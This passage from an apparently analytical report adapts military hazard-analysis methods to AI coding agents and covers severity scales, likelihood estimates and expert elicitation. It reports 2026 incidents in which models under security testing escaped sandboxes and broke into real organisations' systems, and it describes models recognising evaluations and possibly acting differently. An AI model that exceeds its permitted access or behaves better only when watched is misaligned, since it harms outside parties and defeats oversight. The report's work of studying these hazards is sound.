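Doshi and colleagues change the first step: they ask what each affected person values and turn each value into a loss. In their example, an agent resolves calendar clashes. A user adds a medical appointment at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. The agent reveals private information without any attacker or broken tool. An analyst who starts from the user's wish for privacy can find this hazard before it happens and forbid the agent to email private details to people who aren't attending the event.

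The evidence for STPA on AI products is encouraging but limited. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three parts of the text-to-image case: preparing the training data, combining the model with others in a product, and an artist's use of the product. They also applied failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which breaks a system into parts or steps and scores the ways each could fail. They found technical, social and ethical problems without detailed knowledge of the model. Applying one method to one part took the lead author only 10 to 12 hours, which a developer could easily spare. But they present the work as an illustration rather than a full analysis, and they warn that results can differ drastically with the scope the analyst chooses.

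An analyst who diagrams only the finished agent and its tools will miss hazards that began in training. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed uses of STPA on machine learning and found that it had left out the data-driven development process. They added that process to the diagram and demonstrated their version on an automatic emergency brake, a much narrower product than a coding agent.

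*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that influences the result. If developers want an AI system to draft their hazard log, that system needs a hazard analysis too.

The *STPA Primer* claims that STPA finds more causes than older techniques, many of them involving no failure. The lander example makes this plausible, but the claim comes from a text that teaches the method. A longer list also creates more work, because STPA does not rank what it finds. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that STPA, unlike FMEA, does not focus on likelihood. STPA can therefore help fill in the hazard, causal factor and mitigation columns of a PHA, but the analyst has to find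 the probability letter another way.

### A test on the incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. These incidents are a good test of the headings in MIL-STD-882E, because the standard had by then included "modes" and "test procedures" for fourteen years.

OpenAI reported on 21 July that models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that the test machines had internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs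 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions similar disclosures by Meta, and Sinkewicz's *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (2026) reports Google's.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes a related case in its *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access for one test, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

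An analyst using the two headings would have identified the basic condition. The Department of Defense standard gives testing as an example of a mode and requires a rating for each hazard "across all system modes". The analyst would therefore have had to consider an agent that testers had told to break into something, with its usual safeguards switched off, on a computer that might be able to reach the internet. The analyst could have seen that this needed a row in the analysis without knowing about a particular software flaw.

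The row might still have received a low rating. Anthropic admits that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". AISI had in effect already assessed the hazard when it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. The heading would therefore have helped AISI only if it also prompted a new assessment for each new model.

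With STPA, the analyst would have examined the causes in more depth, at least in Anthropic's case. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, which was false, like the lander's touchdown signal. An analyst looking for loss scenarios would have asked what happens if the agent acts on wrong information about its surroundings, and would probably have proposed checking every network connection before the test.

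That check would have prevented the incidents, but wrong information was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as operational failures in which its models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. After closer study, it revised that explanation in September and now describes biased reasoning, in which models disregarded evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. When researchers gave the model from the most worrying incident clearer evidence, its behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. None of the military headings covers this kind of tendency.

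Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't predicted the incidents either. Earlier red-teaming had found milder forms of both behaviours but hadn't revealed how much harm they could lead to. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Once it knew what to look for, it built a simulated version in which the same model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time.

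The incident records worked better, but they came late. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published, and the first two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Its initial search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. For at least six months, then, an analyst who checked the public record would have found no sign of a hazard that had already caused a mishap.

These events also affect the order of the work. The Codex team could test its model's abilities before listing any hazards, because a model that only suggests code can do little damage during a test. But testing the capabilities of an agent that acts on the internet puts outsiders at risk before anyone has decided whether to release it. The developer therefore needs a first version of the hazard log before those tests begin, with rows for the tests themselves.

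### The three hazards as log entries

With the boundary drawn around the agent's access, and with deliberate harm included, the three entries for public use look like this.

| | A: damaged data | B: unauthorised entry | C: help with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent can change or delete data without a person checking each command | The agent can reach outside systems and is able to break into some of them | Anyone with an account can use an agent that is skilled at breaking into systems |
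| Causal factors | A vague request, misleading output from a tool, or planted instructions | A blocked task, unclear limits, and a tendency to keep trying other routes | A user who conceals the purpose, and safeguards that miss it |
| Mishap | A customer permanently loses important records | The agent breaks into the systems of an uninvolved organisation | An attacker uses the agent's help to cause serious damage |
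| Where the entry comes from | Task 202 headings, HAZOP, STPA | Task 202 headings, STPA, incident records | Risk taxonomies, capability evaluations, threat analysis |

A real log would have many more rows, including ones for leaked secrets and insecure code, and use after release would add hazards that nobody had listed. These three entries differ in what supports them. Entry A follows almost directly from the agent's permissions. Real incidents support Entry B, but they happened when testers had told a model to attack something, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Entry C depends on what strangers will try to do, which the developer can't learn by examining the agent.

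## Rating severity when the scale stops at one death

After logging a hazard, the analyst assigns it a severity category. The Department of Defense bases these categories on the possible results of a mishap, and a hazard goes into the highest category for which it meets at least one criterion.

| Category | Death, injury or illness | Environmental damage | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | A death or a permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
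| 2, Critical | A permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3, Marginal | At least one lost working day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4, Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Monetary loss includes the cost of repairing or replacing equipment and buildings, cleaning up, treating injuries and paying any known fines. The definition doesn't mention lost data or lost business, which are most of what a software customer can lose. The analyst assessing the coding agent therefore has to decide whether to count them, and in the example release they are counted.

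### The ceiling

The thresholds in the money column rise by factors of ten up to category 1, which has no upper limit. A tank accident that kills one worker is in category 1, and so is an attack that kills 10,000 people. This does little harm in a workshop or a missile programme, because one possible death is enough reason to give a hazard close attention. But almost every hazard that AI companies' safety policies address would fall in category 1, so the category would not help anyone prioritise them.

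The ceiling also hides some of the benefit of mitigations. If a safeguard cut the worst outcome of an attack from 10,000 deaths to ten, the severity category would stay the same. The Codex team rewrote the criteria but kept this ceiling.

The Department allows a programme to use other definitions, with formal approval, if they derive from the Department's tables. An AI developer could therefore extend the scale upwards and stay close to the standard's method. It should do this before rating any hazards, since a team that already knows its ratings can choose cut-offs to suit them.

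### Where companies and legislators set the bar

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties and sets a much lower threshold for harm. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. According to OpenAI (2026), the older document "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, so the company now works with two definitions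 whose dollar thresholds differ more than a hundredfold.

The lower numbers follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which also counts serious injuries towards the 50. New York's legislature first set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a threshold in deaths or euros. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes "large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security" and other interests. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* concerns capabilities that could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes", and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses capability levels to identify "severe risks". An analyst has to decide what "large-scale"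 means before placing such phrases on a severity scale.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, sets the highest threshold. The top level of its five-level severity scale starts at over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

The next table extends the standard's money column by factors of ten and does the same for deaths, starting from one. The last column shows where each numerical threshold falls.

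| Steps above the start of category 1 | Deaths | Monetary loss | Thresholds that fall here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | $10 million to $100 million | Department of Defense, category 1: deaths and money |
| +1 | 10 to 99 | $100 million to $1 billion | OpenAI, legal definition: deaths |
| +2 | 100 to 999 | $1 billion to $10 billion | OpenAI, legal definition: money |
| +3 | 1,000 to 9,999 | $10 billion to $100 billion | OpenAI, own definition: deaths |
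| +4 | 10,000 to 99,999 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | OpenAI, own definition: money; *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*: money |
| +5 | 100,000 to 999,999 | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | None |
| +6 | 1 million or more | $10 trillion or more | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*: deaths |

The thresholds for deaths and money fall on the same row only in the military standard, which puts one death beside $10 million. OpenAI's legal definition works out at $20 million per death and its own definition at roughly $100 million, while the expert study's top level starts at $100,000 per death. Probably nobody meant these figures as prices for a life, since each threshold applies separately, but they still affect ratings. An attack that killed 5,000 people and cost $5 billion would be at +3 for deaths and +2 for money. The analyst should take the higher step,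 as the Department does within its own categories.

### Worst outcome or average outcome

One hazard can lead to losses of very different sizes. Suppose when the coding agent wrongly deletes data, the loss is $50,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and $20 million in the other. The usual loss is in category 4, the average loss of about $250,000 is in category 3, and the worst loss is in category 1.

The Department's wording, "could result in", points to the worst loss. Safety engineers usually add that the outcome must be credible, which excludes harm that would require several very unlikely coincidences. People disagree about what is credible for a general-purpose model, so the analyst should write down the sequence of events behind the rating and let others challenge it.

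The probability level must then describe the same outcome as the severity category. An analyst who combined the $20 million loss with the frequency of all wrongful deletions would overstate the risk of that loss a hundredfold. It is safer to give the hazard two rows, one for the common small loss and one for the rare large one.

### One large event or many small ones

The coding agent runs a million sessions a day. If one session in 100,000 destroys $1,000 worth of work, the agent causes ten category 4 losses a day. Over a year they add up to about $3.65 million, which would be category 2 as a single loss.

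The Department accounts for repetition in the probability level, but its matrix never rates a category 4 mishap above Medium, however often it happens. OpenAI's legal definition has a similar gap because its thresholds apply to a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

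A developer with this many users should therefore record the expected yearly total beside the severity category. It shouldn't raise the category because of that total, since the probability level already reflects frequency and doing so would count frequency twice.

### Harm without a body count

The military criteria don't cover discrimination, loss of privacy or damage to elections unless someone is hurt or loses money. The expert study's scale covers them and gives written examples for each kind of harm. At the top level, the example for unequal treatment is "systemic oppression at global scale", and the one for democratic norms is "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

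Two analysts are more likely to agree on how serious a privacy breach is if they have such examples, but they can't use the examples to show that a global loss of privacy is as bad as a million deaths. The scale's designers made that judgement when they put the two in the same row.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different method for harms that nobody can count. The analyst describes a scenario in which the harm has fully happened, makes that the top tier, and uses partial versions of it for the lower tiers. For surveillance, the top tier might be a government that uses AI agents to follow all its critics, and a lower one might be a police force that follows a few journalists. This gives the analyst something definite to look for, but harms outside the chosen scenarios get no rating.

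OpenAI has capability tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons and for loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. It considers many manipulation risks better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. That may be right for influence operations, which depend on what users do, but it leaves the severity column blank when someone has to decide whether to release the model.

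### Who bears the harm

A loss of $2 million is category 2 whether it falls on a bank or on a family firm that goes bankrupt. The category also doesn't show whether the people at risk agreed to the risk. The customer in hazard A chose to connect the agent to a database and may profit from doing so, while in hazard B the agent breaks into the systems of an organisation that may never have heard of the product.

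Who bears the harm shouldn't change the severity category, because the category would then mix the size of the harm with its fairness. The log can record who bears it in a separate field. The Codex team did something similar when it noted the distribution of harm beside its rating for biased code. The field would be most useful at risk acceptance, where people outside the company may have nobody representing them.

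### Counting only the harm that the model adds

AI companies often ask how much a model adds to what people could already do, whereas an engineer rating the compressed-air tank doesn't subtract the deaths that an older tank would have caused.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that the harm is "novel", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they would get from "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

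The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose ten models in a row each make an attack slightly easier than the last. A developer that compares each model with its predecessor will find only a small addition every time, even though the ten together have made the attack easy. A fixed baseline such as 2021 prevents this, but it also counts help that people can already get from older models, including downloadable ones. The rating might then greatly overstate how much harm holding back the new model would prevent. The person deciding on release needs to see the model's help compared with the fixed year and, separately, with what is available now.

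Most of this added harm belongs in the probability level. In the second of OpenAI's three tiers, a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon. More people can then make the weapon, but it is no deadlier than before. In the third tier, the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, which could raise the severity as well.

### Proposals for a common scale

If each company sets its own severity levels, outsiders can't compare their ratings or add them up. Caputo and colleagues reported on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held to prepare a common standard. They point out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, but most discussion of risk management is about one company at a time.

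Their preferred tiers are based on estimates of the form "X% chance of Y harm". In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. They think this method suits cyberattacks best, because organisations already report incidents and because AI will probably cause minor harm in weakly defended systems before it causes major harm in well-defended ones. They find it harder to quantify the severity of losing control of an AI system, since the possible outcomes vary so much.

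Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers for uncertain measurements, which would keep a borderline system out of the lower tier. The buffers would grow with the severity of the risk and would suit a PHA, whose first ratings are rough. Caputo and colleagues do not set the cut-offs between tiers. They want governments and public deliberation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer can borrow the form of their tiers but still has to supply the numbers.

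*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal with no named author, would have the US standards body NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

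The proposal doesn't define the levels, but it would base them on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Six months may be too short because nobody has a quantity for AI models comparable to the one used for nuclear facilities. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has an appendix on principles for grading AI safety risks.

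*SciHazard* (2026), a test of how models respond to dangerous scientific questions, has five severity levels that draw partly on MIL-STD-882E. Three AI models rate each question separately and the majority decides. The ratings depend on the scale of the possible harm, whether it could be undone, the intent behind the question, and official lists of dangerous materials. This sorts many questions quickly, but intent affects how likely harm is more than how bad it would be, so a developer couldn't copy these levels into the severity column of a PHA. The three models may also agree because they share mistaken assumptions.

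### Ratings for the three hazards

The example release uses the worst credible outcome of one event, counts the full harm, and notes any steps above category 1.

| | A: damaged data | B: unauthorised entry | C: help with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity category | 2 | 1 | 1, but off the scale at +3 or higher |
| Worst credible outcome | A business loses records worth several million dollars | The break-in disrupts a hospital and a patient dies | A cyberattack causes damage of $10 billion or more |
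| Who bears the harm | The customer | An uninvolved organisation and the people who depend on it | The public |

Hazard A is in category 2 on the assumption, recorded in the log, that the agent can't reach the customer's backups. A business would then lose the records made since its last backup and some days of work, which could plausibly cost a large customer a few million dollars. That figure is a judgement, since the developer doesn't know what its customers' data are worth. If doctors rely on the records, losing them could kill someone, so medical uses need a separate row in category 1.

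Hazard B is in category 1 because an agent that breaks into an unfamiliar system may not know what depends on it. The rating is based on what such a break-in could do, since the incidents of 2026 don't establish this severity. AISI, for example, found that its agents' unsanctioned actions had caused no real-world harm. Hazard B has the highest military grade, but one patient's death is far below the 50 deaths in OpenAI's legal definition, so a developer that logged only hazards above the legal threshold would leave it out.

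Hazard C has the best precedent for its severity. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, three steps above the start of category 1. An attack on hospitals or power supplies might cause more, but a credible upper figure has to come from the threat analysis. NotPetya was created without a coding agent, so the agent may not make the worst attack any worse. But it could put such an attack within reach of many more people, which would raise the probability level.

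## Rating likelihood without a failure history

After assigning a severity category, the analyst gives each hazard a probability level. The Department of Defense defines the levels in words, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. An appendix gives example numbers for the levels, but programmes don't have to use them.

| Level | One item, over its life | Whole fleet | Example probability |
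|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | Happens often | Happens continuously | 0.1 or more |
| B, Probable | Happens several times | Happens frequently | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| C, Occasional | Likely to happen at some time | Happens several times | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| D, Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | One in a million to 0.001 |
| E, Improbable | So unlikely that it may never happen | Unlikely but possible | Less than one in a million |
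| F, Eliminated | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

The Department generally prefers numbers if representative data exist, and otherwise accepts the verbal definitions. A programme that uses numbers must record how it defines them. A frequency is the number of mishaps divided by the exposure during which they occur, such as flight hours, miles driven or years of service. For a fleet, the analyst should also state its size.

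The example numbers don't fit the verbal descriptions well. An event that happens several times in an item's life has a probability close to 1 over that life, but the appendix puts it below 0.1. The numbers make sense only for a shorter exposure, such as one flight, and the programme has to choose that exposure.

Smith (2012), in the conference slides *MIL-STD-882E*, gives an example with a good failure history. The US military's 20,000 deployed mine-resistant trucks rolled over 751 times in just under five years, and 21 of those accidents were fatal. Smith used the fleet wording and rated the hazard C. By the example numbers, with one truck's deployment as the exposure, rollovers of any kind would be B (about 4%) and fatal ones C (about 0.1%). Even with good records, the rating depends on which event the analyst counts and over what exposure.

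A developer about to release a new coding agent has no failure records for it. For software, the standard offers the alternative of rating how much control the software has, but a PHA still needs a probability level for the mishap.

### Six thousand clean sessions

Suppose the developer runs 6,000 test sessions that closely resemble customers' work, and the agent never destroys data the customer needed. The true failure rate could be zero or too low to show up in the tests, but the analyst can work out how high it could plausibly be.

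If the agent fails in a fraction p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

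Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, when n is above 30, to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. For the coding agent, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/6,000, or 5 failures in 10,000 sessions. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such test series would have produced a failure.

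A rate of 0.0005 per session is level D. But the letter changes with the exposure:

| Exposure | Upper bound from the same test | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 0.0005 | D |
| One customer who runs 500 sessions a year | A 22% chance of at least one loss | A |
| The whole service for one day (a million sessions) | 500 losses | A |

The release exposes every customer to the hazard, so the hazard log should record the likelihood rating for the whole service. Rating hazard A per session would give a letter three steps lower from the same evidence, and a less senior person could then approve it.

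Most of those 500 losses would be small, but the severity category for hazard A assumes that a business loses records worth several million dollars. If we assume that one loss in 100 is that expensive, the bound would be five a day, which is still level A.

The developer would need about three million clean sessions to show that the rate is below one in a million. Even then, the whole service could have up to one loss a day. Lowering that bound to one loss a year would take about 1.1 billion clean sessions, which no developer will run as a test. The public service would reach three million sessions in three days, so the best evidence about hazard A comes from customers whom the developer has already exposed to it. This is a good reason to begin with a small share of the traffic, although at 1% of the expected volume it would take 300 days to reach three million sessions.

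### What counts as a trial

The rule of three applies only when trials are independent and represent real use. If the developer's 6,000 sessions were 60 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent behaved much the same each time, they would be closer to 60 trials than to 6,000. The bound for a new task would then be about 3/60, or 5%. Tests also often fail to represent real use because developers run them on tidy sample databases with working tools, while customers have half-finished migrations and poorly understood scripts.

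Real failures also come in clusters. If a popular copying tool starts reporting success before it has finished copying, thousands of agents may delete originals on the same day. An average failure rate per session doesn't show this clustering, and the developer may see months of use without a failure before a cluster occurs.

Another objection is that an upper bound makes a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when someone uses them in later calculations. It recommends combining the test result with whatever else the analyst knows, and says "it is better to be candid than conservative." Suppose an older version of the agent lost data in 20 of every million real sessions, and the analyst counts this record as 100,000 trials of the new version, with 2 failures. Adding the 6,000 clean trials gives 2 failures in 106,000,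 or about 19 losses a day, far below the bound of 500. The analyst has to defend the figure of 100,000, because the result depends on it.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out another problem with multiplying bounds. Suppose a loss requires both the agent and a filter to fail, and each has a clean test record. If both failure rates were at their upper bounds, the chance of two clean records would be only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The product of the bounds is therefore much more pessimistic than the 95% label suggests. But it could also be too optimistic if the same misleading message causes both the agent and the filter to fail.

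### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three works only if a system behaves the same in tests as in real use. A valve does, but many AI models can tell when they are being tested and could behave differently.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts of both kinds and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones. One weakness of the measurement is that about 11% of the variation in one experiment came from which model had written the real-use transcripts.

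The models' internal activity also shows this ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7.

Neither result establishes that a model acts on what it detects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence on this, which is mixed. One 2026 study found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. But researchers have trained a model to behave differently when it recognises a test, so the problem is possible. An outside evaluator also declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models,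 argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

Simulated tests could understate or overstate how likely a model is to behave badly. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences.

For hazard A, suppose the agent is more careful whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises half of the 6,000 sessions. Only the other 3,000 provide evidence about ordinary use, so the bound doubles to 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 losses a day. If the agent recognises every session, the developer has no bound, and running three million more sessions would not help. The developer could make the tests more realistic or compare them with logs from limited access, but it usually won't know how many sessions the agent recognised.

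### Why attackers have no failure rate

Hazard C, help with a serious attack, is harder still. The developer can measure how well the agent breaks into test systems and how often its safeguards stop a disguised request. The likelihood of an attack also depends on facts about people:

- how many people want to cause this kind of damage
- how many of them would try in a given year
- whether they could get the same help elsewhere, for instance from a downloadable model

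These numbers also change in response to the developer's decisions, since attackers look for ways round each safeguard.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism risk, because terrorists research their options before they choose. In a reply to critics, they add that even an analyst who tries to allow for what attackers know may produce estimates that are "worse than useless" if the attackers know something the analyst does not. For example, an analyst might rate an attack on a water company as unlikely because its systems look well defended. An attacker who has found an unprotected connection will choose that company because of it, and the defenders may have moved elsewhere because of the low rating.

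Brown and Cox's objection is strongest against using a probability to decide which target to defend. A developer deciding on release is asking more broadly whether attacks of any kind will become more common, but it still has to count people who hide what they are doing.

### Capability tests as a stand-in

AI companies mostly rely on capability scores because capability is what they can measure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores are inputs to a risk estimate, and that decision-makers need the estimate itself, expressed in units of harm and likelihood.

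In biology, results on computer-based tasks can differ widely from results in a laboratory. Scale Labs and its research partners found that novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several computer-based biosecurity tasks. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and let about half of them use AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, too few for the trial to show a difference in either direction.

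An analyst who had seen only the computer tasks might have raised the likelihood rating for a biological attack by a letter or two, but might not have raised it at all after seeing the laboratory trial. The trial is closer to the real hazard, but the models it tested are now well over a year old, and neither the trial nor the computer tasks measure how many people would attempt an attack.

### Asking experts

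When there are no data, risk analysts often ask experts in a structured way. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. In the version used in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), experts each time give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. This is better than a meeting where the most senior person picks a letter for the likelihood, because it records the experts' uncertainty and reasons.

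Getting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single ransomware scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same answer for an easy AI task and a very hard one.

Experts on AI and biology have also been wrong in both directions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, five times the true figure. The median was 40% among virologists and 16% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in other fields. So knowing the subject did not make forecasts more accurate, at least in this one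 trial.

Experts were too confident that AI would help people with lab work, but in Williams, Righetti and colleagues' *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), they underestimated how soon it would pass a written test. Most of the experts and forecasters in that study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

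Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold spread that covers levels D to B. The forecasts moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's answers. Some of that change was probably learning and some conformity, and the survey can't separate the two.

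### Multiplying the steps

An analyst can describe how the harm would happen and estimate each step, instead of estimating a single overall probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out such a method, which Murray and colleagues applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

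Estimating each factor separately lets a reader who disagrees see which number to dispute. In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of completing all three is 0.05, so there are 100 successful attacks a year. At $1 million each, they cost $100 million. If the agent raises the probability of the middle step from 0.2 to 0.4, the total doubles to $200 million. If it also attracts another 100 groups, the total reaches $300 million.

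For the real models, Murray and colleagues began with a baseline in which AI gave attackers no significant help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular test problems. They repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of yearly losses. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected loss. The team assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's abilities, so the results correspond to an initial rating, before any safeguards.

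The nine human experts estimated only the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model that played five different experts. Where they could compare the two, the model's estimates of step probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

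Small errors compound in this kind of model. The ransomware scenario multiplies ten factors, so if each were 50% too high, the product would be about 58 times too high. Some errors will cancel out, but not if they share a cause, such as experts all overestimating how useful AI is. The baseline is also weak, because attackers don't publish their failures and many victims keep quiet. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

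### A published estimate, with its spread

The fullest published estimate for a single hazard is about biology. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asked what a capability result would imply for the yearly chance that a lone attacker, or a very small group, starts an epidemic. The model has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of training
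- the share of them with the technical ability
- the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would still stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti drew on past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. In the main scenario, AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and gives competent help with planning. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and supplied their own figures. The table compares these with estimates from Williams and colleagues, who asked about any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. Their estimates in the AI column are conditional on AI matching a top team of virologists.

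| Who estimated | Yearly probability before | With the AI ability | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | C, then B |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | C, then C |
| Williams and colleagues' experts, median | 0.3% | 1.5% | C, then B |

The figures in brackets are 90% ranges. Righetti's central estimate with AI is equivalent to about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, and its range covers three levels, from C to A. The medians agree quite well, though Righetti's reviewers were responding to the analysis and may have stayed close to it.

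For the intent parameter, Righetti estimates that about 0.3 per million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would attempt an attack in a given year, and a lower share of everyone else. Lone attackers have so rarely attempted anything of this kind that nobody can check these estimates against a count of past cases. But a tenfold error in the intent parameter would change the final answer about tenfold, however carefully a developer had measured the model's ability.

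### Probabilistic risk assessment without components

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use a more complete version of this approach, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and calculate the probability of each, usually from component failure rates. Smith gives a small example, a fault tree for a gun that fires by accident. The tree shows which combinations of component failures would fire the gun, and combining the failure rates gives a probability of about 1 in 9,000.

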